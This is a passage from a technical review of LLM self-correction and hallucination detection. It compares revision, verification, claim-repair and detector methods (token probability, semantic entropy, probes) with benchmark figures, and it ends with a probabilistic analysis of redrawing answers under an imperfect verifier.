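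Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, saw a similar pattern over five rounds with six models. In one of their two tasks, the models answered questions that invite common misconceptions. When the models answered freely, the early rounds replaced many misconceptions with true answers, but later rounds increasingly broke correct ones. When the models chose from fixed options, they made few changes of either kind. Constant rates of repair and breakage therefore describe repeated revision of free text poorly.

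One remedy is to keep earlier versions. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), 22.7% of simple retries made the output worse. The proportion fell to 8.2% when the system stopped once improvement stalled, broke off back-and-forth changes, and restored an earlier version when a revision seemed worse. The system still needs a way to tell which version is better, so the quality of the error detector limits how well this works.

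The fix rate also varies with the kind of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected about 20%. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting up the problem incorrectly. The paper proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to correct. GPT-OSS 120B is a counterexample, since it was among the most accurate models in the Thought-ICS study and also gained the most.

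### A CoVe-style check of reasoning

Samanta and colleagues also replaced the direct check with factored verification. The model writes up to five questions about its solution, answers each with only the original problem as context, and then judges the solution against those answers.

Over all eight models, this raised the share of wrong answers caught from 55% to 59%, while the share of right answers passed stayed at 89%. The averages conceal large differences (all figures in per cent):

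| Model | Wrong caught: direct | Wrong caught: CoVe-style | Right passed: direct | Right passed: CoVe-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77 | 54 | 43 | 76 |
| Llama 8B | 59 | 76 | 77 | 68 |
| Llama 70B | 42 | 43 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen 7B | 15 | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen 14B | 21 | 52 | 97 | 90 |
| Qwen 32B | 43 | 46 | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85 | 79 | 89 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88 | 85 | 92 | 96 |

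Only Llama 70B improved on both measures. Most of the others made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Qwen 14B, which had approved nearly everything, became much stricter, and Llama 3B, which had rejected most of its correct answers, became more lenient. The value of $d'$, calculated from these figures as for Gemma's verdicts, rose by 0.2 to 0.3 in six of the eight models. The separate questions therefore seem to help a model tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but only slightly.

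The better check raised the accuracy gain slightly, from 3.3 points to 4.1. The gain rose to 6.1 points in a version called Thought-ICS-F, which also let the model read its own criticism while writing the new attempt. For comparison, the researchers adapted the whole CoVe procedure to reasoning, with up to ten rounds. Averaging their results gives a gain of 1.9 points.

The same paper also reports figures for majority voting, which takes ten samples and chooses the most common answer without checking any of them. Averaged over all the questions, it raised accuracy by 7.8 points, more than Thought-ICS-F. Each method generated about 12,000 extra tokens per question on average. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate runs and the token budgets were not matched for each model. Majority voting gained more on six of the eight models, but Thought-ICS-F did far better on the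 two GPT-OSS models.

The two GPT-OSS models may have benefited from something other than checking. They normally reason at length before answering, but the researchers left this stage empty so that all the reasoning would be visible. The 120B model's first solutions averaged only 527 tokens, while verification took about 10,000. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 28% to 83%. Much of that gain probably came from letting the model do the reasoning it couldn't do before its first answer.

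### Rechecks that only confirm

Reasoning models also check their work without being told to. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps that four such models wrote while solving mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were comments on the reasoning itself. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of these comments were rechecks of results the model already had, and about 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed the result.

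This does not mean the models are bad at checking. If 90% of the intermediate results are right, a perfect verifier would confirm 90% of them. Assessing the rechecks requires knowing how many of the confirmed results were wrong, which the labels don't include.

The figures are better evidence of wasted rechecks. The models commented on their own work most often on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the study. Long and colleagues collected past rechecks and labelled each by whether it had found an error. When the model began a recheck that resembled those that had found no error, the program inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut the number of tokens by up to 20.3% and left accuracy about the same, so most of the skipped rechecks were probably unnecessary.

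### Agents that can test their work

A model that controls a computer can compile its program, run it and read the error messages. In one task, the model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its first version applied a rule in the wrong direction. Coq rejected the proof and showed the line and the two expressions that didn't match, which was information the model's own answer didn't contain. The model rewrote that step, and the second version passed.

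In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models on 89 command-line tasks. For each run, they identified when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state, and graded it with the official test, which the agent never saw.

The agents' first complete solutions were right 31.9% of the time, and their final ones 57.3%. Nearly every agent tested its solution, but the tests exposed only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the ones exposed. The agents were much better at leaving correct work alone, since 90.3% of correct solutions passed the tests.

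When a test reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, but solutions with no reported error were right only 51.5% of the time. Two thirds of the first solutions were wrong, so a test that misses four in ten of the wrong ones passes about as many wrong solutions as right ones.

Detection and repair varied separately across the models:

| Model | First solution right | Errors exposed | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
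|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

Qwen3.5-9B exposed more of its errors than GPT-5.5 did but could repair far fewer. A likely reason is that its errors were cruder, such as programs that didn't run.

The detection rates count only the first round of tests after the solution was complete. Errors that this round exposed and the agent then repaired account for about 19 points of GPT-5.5's 29-point gain in accuracy. Later tests probably caught some of the other errors, so the detection rate over a whole run is likely to be higher than 61%.

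The researchers also trained three Qwen models to check better. The model being trained wrote a solution, a stronger model took over to test and repair it, and the training used only the stronger model's part. Final accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points. After training, the models turned a right solution into a wrong one in fewer than 2% of tasks.

### Deleting, quoting or rewriting a claim

Most factual text can't be checked with a compiler, and an answer contains many claims, so a system also has to decide what to do with each claim it flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three options on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, with unsupported passages in the answers marked by human annotators.

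A detector first picked out 916 suspicious answers. A program split them into 7,926 claims, and a Qwen model estimated how likely the document was to support each one. Claims below 50% went to repair:

- *Deletion* removed the claim.
- *Extraction* replaced it with the most similar passage from the document, or deleted it if the passage failed a further check.
- *Rewriting* had a smaller model rephrase the claim. If the new version failed the check, the system tried extraction and then deletion.

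In one answer, a claim gave the date of a woman's arrest and said she could face 15 years in prison. The document supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the other two methods kept the prison term. Extraction could also fail badly, as when it replaced a claim about a restaurant's pleasant atmosphere with a complaint about its menu.

Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported claims. The table shows the share of answers in which they found any and the share of text that remained.

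| | Original | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 judge | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 judge | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods the same way, but they disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Deletion reduced the rate by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. The judges were also far too strict. Of the answers in which annotators found no errors, Qwen flagged 74%, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

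This strictness also casts some doubt on the ranking. A judge flags an answer if it flags even one passage, so a judge that often flags sound passages will flag shorter answers less often. The ranking exactly tracks the amount of text kept, so length alone could explain part of it.

The comparison with the human annotations is more informative. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the annotated text, of which 1,206 were unsupported. The verifier flagged 1,035 of these and missed the other 171, a false acceptance rate of 14%. It also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims, a false alarm rate of 27%. Deleting everything it flagged would raise the share of supported claims from 83% to 96%, but would remove about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

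The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Deletion left 75% of their text and rewriting left 90%. Rewriting removes less text partly because it keeps the sound part of a mixed claim, though it still deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims. Nobody assessed whether the repaired answers were still useful or readable.

### How many true claims survive a rewrite

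The share of text kept doesn't show whether the remaining claims are the true ones. In *FactCorrector*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) had people check this for a small sample. Their system splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and combines the evidence into a probability that the claim is true. A model then rewrites the answer using a list of the doubtful claims and the evidence against them.

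The 30 original answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The rewrite corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims and failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, or about 1.6 corrected and 1.2 lost per answer. A lost claim may just be missing, which is usually less harmful than a false one. If losing a correct claim counts as much as correcting a wrong one, then at these rates rewriting helps only when less than 71% of the original claims are correct, compared with 66% in these answers.

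Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested several correction methods on 100 true claims, with documents for and against them, so the right response was to change nothing. FactCorrector preserved the meaning in 60–87% of cases, as rated by a judge model, depending on the language model it used. A model that revised from memory alone preserved it in only 17–30%. Some of the rewrites rated as not preserving the meaning may still have been true but longer or different, so these figures do not show how many new errors the methods introduced.

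Revision was more likely to lower precision when the original text was already accurate, as the break-even formula predicts. Nearly every method raised precision on answers to popular-science questions, where 62–78% of the claims were supported. On answers to history questions that were already about 89% precise, the four competing methods lowered precision in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop occurred when GPT-OSS 120B revised from memory, which reduced precision by roughly two fifths.

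FactCorrector never lowered average precision, but its design largely guarantees this. It accepts a rewrite only if its fact-checker scores the new version higher, and the researchers graded the results with the same fact-checker. Keeping the draft unless the revision scores better is a sensible precaution for any of these methods, provided the score is reliable.

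## Hallucination detectors: what they read and how reliable they are

A hallucination detector outputs a number, unlike most of the verifiers described so far, which are language models that assess a claim in words. Most detectors compute this number from the language model's own token probabilities, the agreement among its repeated answers, or its internal activations. These signals often accompany errors, but how closely varies with the model, the task and the implementation.

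### Token probability

The cheapest detectors use the token probabilities that the model computes anyway. The *perplexity* of a single token $t_i$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_i = \frac{1}{p(t_i \mid \text{text before } t_i)}$$

If "1932" had probability 0.55, its perplexity is about 1.8. A token with probability 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. *Token entropy* measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens $v$, whichever one it then picked:

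$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

To score a name or date that spans several tokens, Obeso and colleagues take the highest value among them.

A token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. After "The bridge opened", the next word could be "in", "on" or "to", and each could begin a true sentence. Conversely, once a model has written the first piece of a rare surname, the remaining pieces are almost certain, even if the surname is wrong. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five reasoning models, later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first, and digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words. An answer full of formulas can therefore look more certain than one in prose, regardless of which is right.

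### Disagreement between samples

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023 and which Dhuliawala and colleagues compared with CoVe, looks for such differences. Once the model has answered the prompt several more times, one version works like this:

1. A program splits the original answer into sentences.
2. For each sentence and each new sample, an entailment model estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence.
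3. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities.

Suppose the original answer gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened. Of five new samples, three give 1932, with a contradiction probability of 0.9 each, and two give 1931, with 0.05 each. The sentence's score is the average, 0.56. The method needs only text, so it works with models whose internals are hidden, but it requires generating several extra answers for every one it checks.

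### Semantic entropy

"1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, ignores such differences by sorting the samples into groups by meaning. Two samples normally belong together if each implies the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$, then

$$H^{\mathrm{SE}} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

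Suppose that seven of ten samples give 1932, two give 1931 and one gives 1930. Then

$$H^{\mathrm{SE}} = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would score $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$.

If a bridge opened in 1932 and all ten samples give 1931, the error scores zero, the same as a correct answer that the model gives every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens, using seven datasets and models that included GPT-5.4. Among the questions with hallucinated answers, all the samples fell into one group in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous trivia questions, and in 99% on a set of financial summaries.

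The 99% is probably due in part to how the researchers formed the groups. They represented each text as a list of numbers and grouped texts whose lists were similar enough. Two long summaries that differ in one figure will have almost identical lists. A variant that uses the similarities directly, without forming groups, had an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples evidently differed in ways that the grouping hid.

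Token probabilities helped detect some of the errors that all the samples shared. When all the samples fell into one group, wrong answers typically had higher token uncertainty than right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21–56% of the wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative signal.

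Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than any particular answer. In the example with three groups, the score is 0.80 whether the system shows the user 1932 or 1930. The score can flag the question as risky, but it can't identify the best of the ten samples.

### Probes and the labels they need

A probe learns to recognise errors from the model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues used probes to predict whether Gemma would approve its own answer, whereas a hallucination probe predicts whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

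$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$ in one layer. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Calculating this score takes almost no computation, so a system can monitor it as the model writes and stop the model if the score gets too high.

The expensive part is finding out which tokens in the training text are wrong. Obeso and colleagues did it as follows:

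1. Language models answered prompts that asked for as many names, dates and other details as possible. The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set, and a new one ten times as large that covers specialised topics, biographies, citations and court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each entity (a name, date, quantity or citation, for example) as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The last two both counted as hallucinated.
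3. A program discarded any marked passage that did not match the answer word for word, because Claude sometimes flagged text that the answer didn't contain.

The detector checks entities rather than claims because an entity corresponds to specific tokens in the text, while splitting text into claims involves rewording it. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities.

The training also had to allow for labels that cover more than the error. For example, a label may cover all of "born in 2002" when only the "02" is wrong. One part of the loss therefore trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in a hallucinated entity and a low score to every token in a supported one.

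A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a training penalty that keeps the output close to the original model's. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
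| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The gap on LongFact between the linear probe (0.87) and semantic entropy (0.71) may partly be due to how Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long text. They cut the answer off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. But a sentence that begins "She studied in" can correctly continue with "Paris" or "the 1920s", so the score also rises when several continuations are true. The adapted method did no better than token entropy, which needs no extra samples.

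On short answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe (0.94 vs. 0.92). The TriviaQA test is also easier than it looks, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got either right or wrong on all five attempts.

At a 10% false alarm rate on LongFact, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated entities and the LoRA probe caught 72%. The hypothetical verifier in the first section had similar rates, and most of its flags fell on correct claims when only 4% of claims were wrong.

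Training on long answers carried over to short ones much better than the reverse. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind the specialised probes on LongFact, no matter how many examples they had. Short answers are far cheaper to label, however.

The probes also worked on text from other models when that text was run through the probe's own model. Their scores typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A probe that does this well on another model's text must be responding mostly to the text itself rather than to traces of the generating model's uncertainty. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may include facts that a smaller model hasn't learned.

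Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence in their previous answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81–0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58–0.68 on long answers, and training the models on this task barely helped. The models could still see their full answer, as they can see the draft in joint CoVe, so the result doesn't rule out that separate open questions would work better.

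The main limitation is that the labelling method is designed for invented or misplaced details, so it can miss false claims about how real things are related. For example, a sentence can name a real scientist and a real academy and still be false because the scientist never belonged to it. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases. Claude also labelled the test data, so the probes' scores partly reflect how well they reproduce its judgements, including its mistakes.

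### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with truth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the type of task is one such feature in RAGTruth, the collection of document-based answers on which Mulakkayala and colleagues tested repair methods. When Llama 2 7B turned structured data into prose, 86% of its answers contained unsupported material, compared with 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries.

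Dubanowska and colleagues built a detector that flags every data-to-text answer and passes everything else, without using the content of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.71. Two published probe methods scored 0.70 and 0.71, and ReDeEP, a leading detector that combines attention with other internal signals, scored 0.73 to 0.75. Within individual tasks, one version of ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64. The data-to-text prompts use a distinctive format, which a linear probe could identify perfectly from the activations.

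They then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA (a small neural network) | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

The first column exaggerates the drop because it includes whatever the detectors gained from recognising the task. A fairer comparison uses only question answering. Logistic regression scored 0.69 on RAGTruth's questions, but when trained on those questions and tested on SQuAD, it still fell to 0.51, about the level of guessing.

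Several differences from the RAGTruth detectors may explain why the probes of Obeso and colleagues did as well on medical questions as on LongFact. The probes were trained on about 25,000 answers on a wide range of topics, with a label for each entity, while the RAGTruth detectors were trained on three tasks with one label per answer. The medical test also changed the topic but not the kind of error or the labeller. Neither study tests which of these differences matters most, so it is sensible to test a probe on the kind of text it will be used on.

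Detectors that read only the text can fail in the same way. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six types of hallucination measure on four datasets and 37 models, and compared several with human labels. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, had an F1 of 0.74 to 0.83 on three dialogue datasets. On the two parts of HaluEval, another benchmark, it scored 0.49 and 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56.

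Another measure, Q², generates questions about a model's answer, finds answers to them in the source and compares these with the model's answer. This is similar to CoVe, but with a document to check against. On a different scale, on which the researchers put guessing at 0.50, Q² scored 0.82 on HaluEval's question answering but 0.54 on its dialogue. GPT-4's judgments matched people's most consistently, with an F1 between 0.66 and 0.84.

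Kulkarni and colleagues also show that a useless measure can appear accurate. One automatic scorer labelled every answer as hallucinated. On two datasets, its labels largely matched those of the accurate judges because most answers were hallucinated.

Faulty labels can also inflate detectors' scores. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), studies that label answers by their word overlap with a reference systematically overestimate detectors' performance, and answer length alone can work as well as a complex method. A long correct answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference, so these labels may give a detector a high score for simply tracking length.

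### OpenHalDet

Published results are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, prompts and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to tasks from 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the detectors. In "stated confidence", the model gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and in "self-evaluation", it says whether its answer is correct.

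| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (another probe) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

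The probes score highest, but under the most favorable conditions, because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20% of the same dataset. The SAPLMA probe fell from 0.75 to 0.55 when Dubanowska and colleagues moved it from RAGTruth to SQuAD. The benchmark doesn't test probes on datasets they weren't trained on.

Detector scores also vary widely between tasks, which averages don't show. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool use and 0.67 on news summaries. No detector scored above 0.70 on the summaries for any of the four models.

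Semantic entropy's poor result in OpenHalDet may be partly due to how the method was run. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.71 in OpenHalDet and 0.91 in the tests of Obeso and colleagues. Perplexity scored about 0.90 in both, so the choice of questions is probably not the main reason for the gap. OpenHalDet used five samples instead of ten and a different model to group them.

They also weighted each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally. If the log-probabilities of two long solutions differ by 10, their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000. One sample can then hold nearly all the weight, pushing the entropy towards zero even if every sample gives a different answer. This may explain why semantic entropy did little better than guessing on mathematics with both Llama models (0.51 and 0.52).

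None of the AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although detectors that are close to guessing should fall below it about half the time. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for deciding whether a high or low score means "more suspect". Reversing every score that points the wrong way would produce this pattern. If they did this, the weakest results are too favourable, because a user has to know the direction in advance.

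The benchmark's timings are a good reason to try simple methods first. On four datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 answers and had an average AUROC of 0.77. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had the same AUROC but took 441 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating five more answers to each question.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning before answering usually makes a model more accurate, but the remaining errors can be harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions and the probability of the chosen option as the detector. The table gives results for two models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

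| Model and test | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | AUROC, direct | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

This probably happens for the same reason that a draft in the prompt is so harmful in CoVe. Once a model has written several steps that lead to option B, B is by far the most likely continuation, even if the steps were unsound. The probability at that point measures how well the answer fits the reasoning.

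Part of the drop may also be a selection effect. Reasoning probably corrects the answers the model was unsure about, which were the easiest errors to detect, so the AUROCs with and without reasoning are measured on different sets of errors. Reasoning is still worthwhile for most users, since it halved the number of errors R1-Distill-Llama-8B made on MMLU.

In further tests with open-ended questions and summaries, Cheng and colleagues found that detectors based on disagreement between samples degraded less than those based on internal states or self-evaluation. But disagreement-based detectors still performed poorly in *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026), which tested two reasoning models on four benchmarks. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.63 and semantic entropy's from 0.41 to 0.73, with about half of the results within 0.03 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

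Fang and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to steps that are irrelevant to the answer or that later steps repeat. When they grouped similar steps and kept one from each group, a probe did better if they kept the latest step rather than the earliest. Their method trains a small network to recognise uninformative steps, using how strongly the final answer attends to each step as the training signal. The method then removes those steps before a detector scores the answer. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC by up to 19 points, and the best result was 0.87.

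An error in a long trace may also disappear later if the model corrects itself. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats hallucination as a state that changes during reasoning, rather than a property of single steps. The method needs the model's internal states, which commercial services rarely provide. Even access to token probabilities can be limited. When Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for each token from GPT-5.4, they received only one.

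### From ranking answers to choosing text

A benchmark AUROC usually pools answers to many questions, so a detector can score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a certainty of 1. Only one answer to the second is right, and all ten get a certainty of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5 because all ten answers get the same score. Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, so its AUROC within a question is always 0.5.

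Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty with five models on competition mathematics and GPQA's science questions. For every model, each measure was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC within a question was close to 0.5, the level of chance, with all four measures.

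Signs of a question's difficulty appeared early in the reasoning, while weaker signs of a correct answer were concentrated near the end. The researchers used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample, and late certainty to weight each answer's vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary vote among 256 answers, and used 82% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the difficulty signal. Weighting the votes helped some models more than others.

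Even a perfect ranking of the answers to a question doesn't guarantee the right choice. Suppose four of five answers make the same error and each have a certainty of 1, while the only correct answer has a certainty of 2. Best-of-N picks the correct answer, but a vote weighted by certainty picks the wrong one, 4 to 2.

AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because models' stated confidence is often badly scaled. But a system that stops writing when a score passes 0.6 depends on the scale. If every score were halved on a new model, the AUROC would stay the same, but the system would never stop.

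The accuracy of the answers a user sees also depends on how accurate the model was before filtering. *LProp* (2026) compares semantic entropy on HotpotQA for two Qwen models. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC with Qwen2.5 (0.83 against 0.75). But when the system discarded the most suspect answers first, the answers it kept were less accurate with Qwen2.5 (0.73 against 0.80, averaged over different cut-offs), probably because Qwen2.5 gave fewer correct answers to begin with.

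Finally, benchmarks test detectors on text that no detector has filtered. If a system deletes every entity that the LoRA probe flags at the 10% setting, the 28% of errors that remain all scored below the threshold. Rechecking the remaining entities with the same scores and threshold would find none of these errors.

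## Theory: what an imperfect detector can and cannot gain

A system can throw out an answer that its detector flags and draw another, and a short calculation shows how much this can improve accuracy.

### Drawing until the verifier accepts

Suppose a model's answer is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. A single draw is right and accepted with probability $pa$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)b$. If the system draws independent answers until the verifier accepts one, the chance that this one is right is

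$$A = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. Extra draws make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but an answer accepted on the hundredth draw is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first.

With the rates from Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers, $p = 0.755$, $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.68$, so

$$A = \frac{0.740}{0.740 + 0.167} \approx 81.6\%$$

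Dividing the chance of being right by the chance of being wrong gives $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$. The verifier multiplies the odds by $a/b$, which is only 1.44 here. Fewer false acceptances would help far more than fewer false alarms:

| Verifier | $a$ | $b$ | Accepted answers that are right | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's rates | 0.98 | 0.68 | 81.6% | 91% |
| No false alarms | 1.00 | 0.68 | 81.9% | 92% |
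| Half the false acceptances | 0.98 | 0.34 | 89.9% | 82% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.80 | 0.20 | 92.5% | 65% |

The simplest way to use such a verifier is to draw one answer and abstain if the verifier rejects it. With Gemma's rates, the system answers about 91% of questions and gets 81.6% of those right. Per 1,000 questions, it withholds 78 wrong answers and 15 right ones.

Redrawing is meant to reach the same accuracy without leaving questions unanswered. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the share of questions answered correctly with at most $N$ draws, counting a question as failed if the verifier accepts none of them. Writing $s = pa + (1-p)b$ for the chance that a draw is accepted,

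$$S_N = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

In the example, this is 74.0% with one draw, 80.9% with two and 81.6% with three, and more draws barely change it. The average number of draws until acceptance is $1/s$, which is 1.1 here.

### When questions differ in difficulty

The 81.6% for redrawing requires every question to have the same $p$. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far redrawing falls short of perfect accuracy on a single question. Rearranged, their result gives the gain over an unchecked answer:

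$$A - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{s}$$

The gain is zero if $a = b$, because the verifier then can't tell right from wrong. It is also zero if $p$ is 0 or 1. Suppose Gemma always got 75.5% of the questions right and always got the rest wrong. Redrawing would then only produce more wrong answers to the hard questions until the verifier let one through, and accuracy would stay at 75.5%. (If the verifier always gave the same verdict on the same answer, it would never accept some of them, and the system would have to abstain.)

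Most cases lie in between. If 60% of questions had $p = 0.95$ and the other 40% had $p = 0.4625$, the average would still be 0.755, but redrawing would reach 80.0%. Any spread in difficulty lowers the accuracy of redrawing when $a$ and $b$ stay the same. The spread doesn't affect abstaining after one draw, because that accuracy depends only on the average rates.

Difficulty does vary a lot in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems, according to Iyengar. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The figure calculated from the model's success rate on each problem is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

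### More checks and stricter checks

Running the same check several times and taking a majority vote can lower accuracy. Suppose each verdict in the example were an independent draw with the same rates. A majority of three checks would accept 99.9% of right answers, up from 98%, but also 76% of wrong ones, up from 68%. Accuracy would fall from 81.6% to 80.2%. With many checks, the majority would accept nearly everything. Requiring all three checks to agree would instead raise accuracy to 90%, with 79% of answers accepted.

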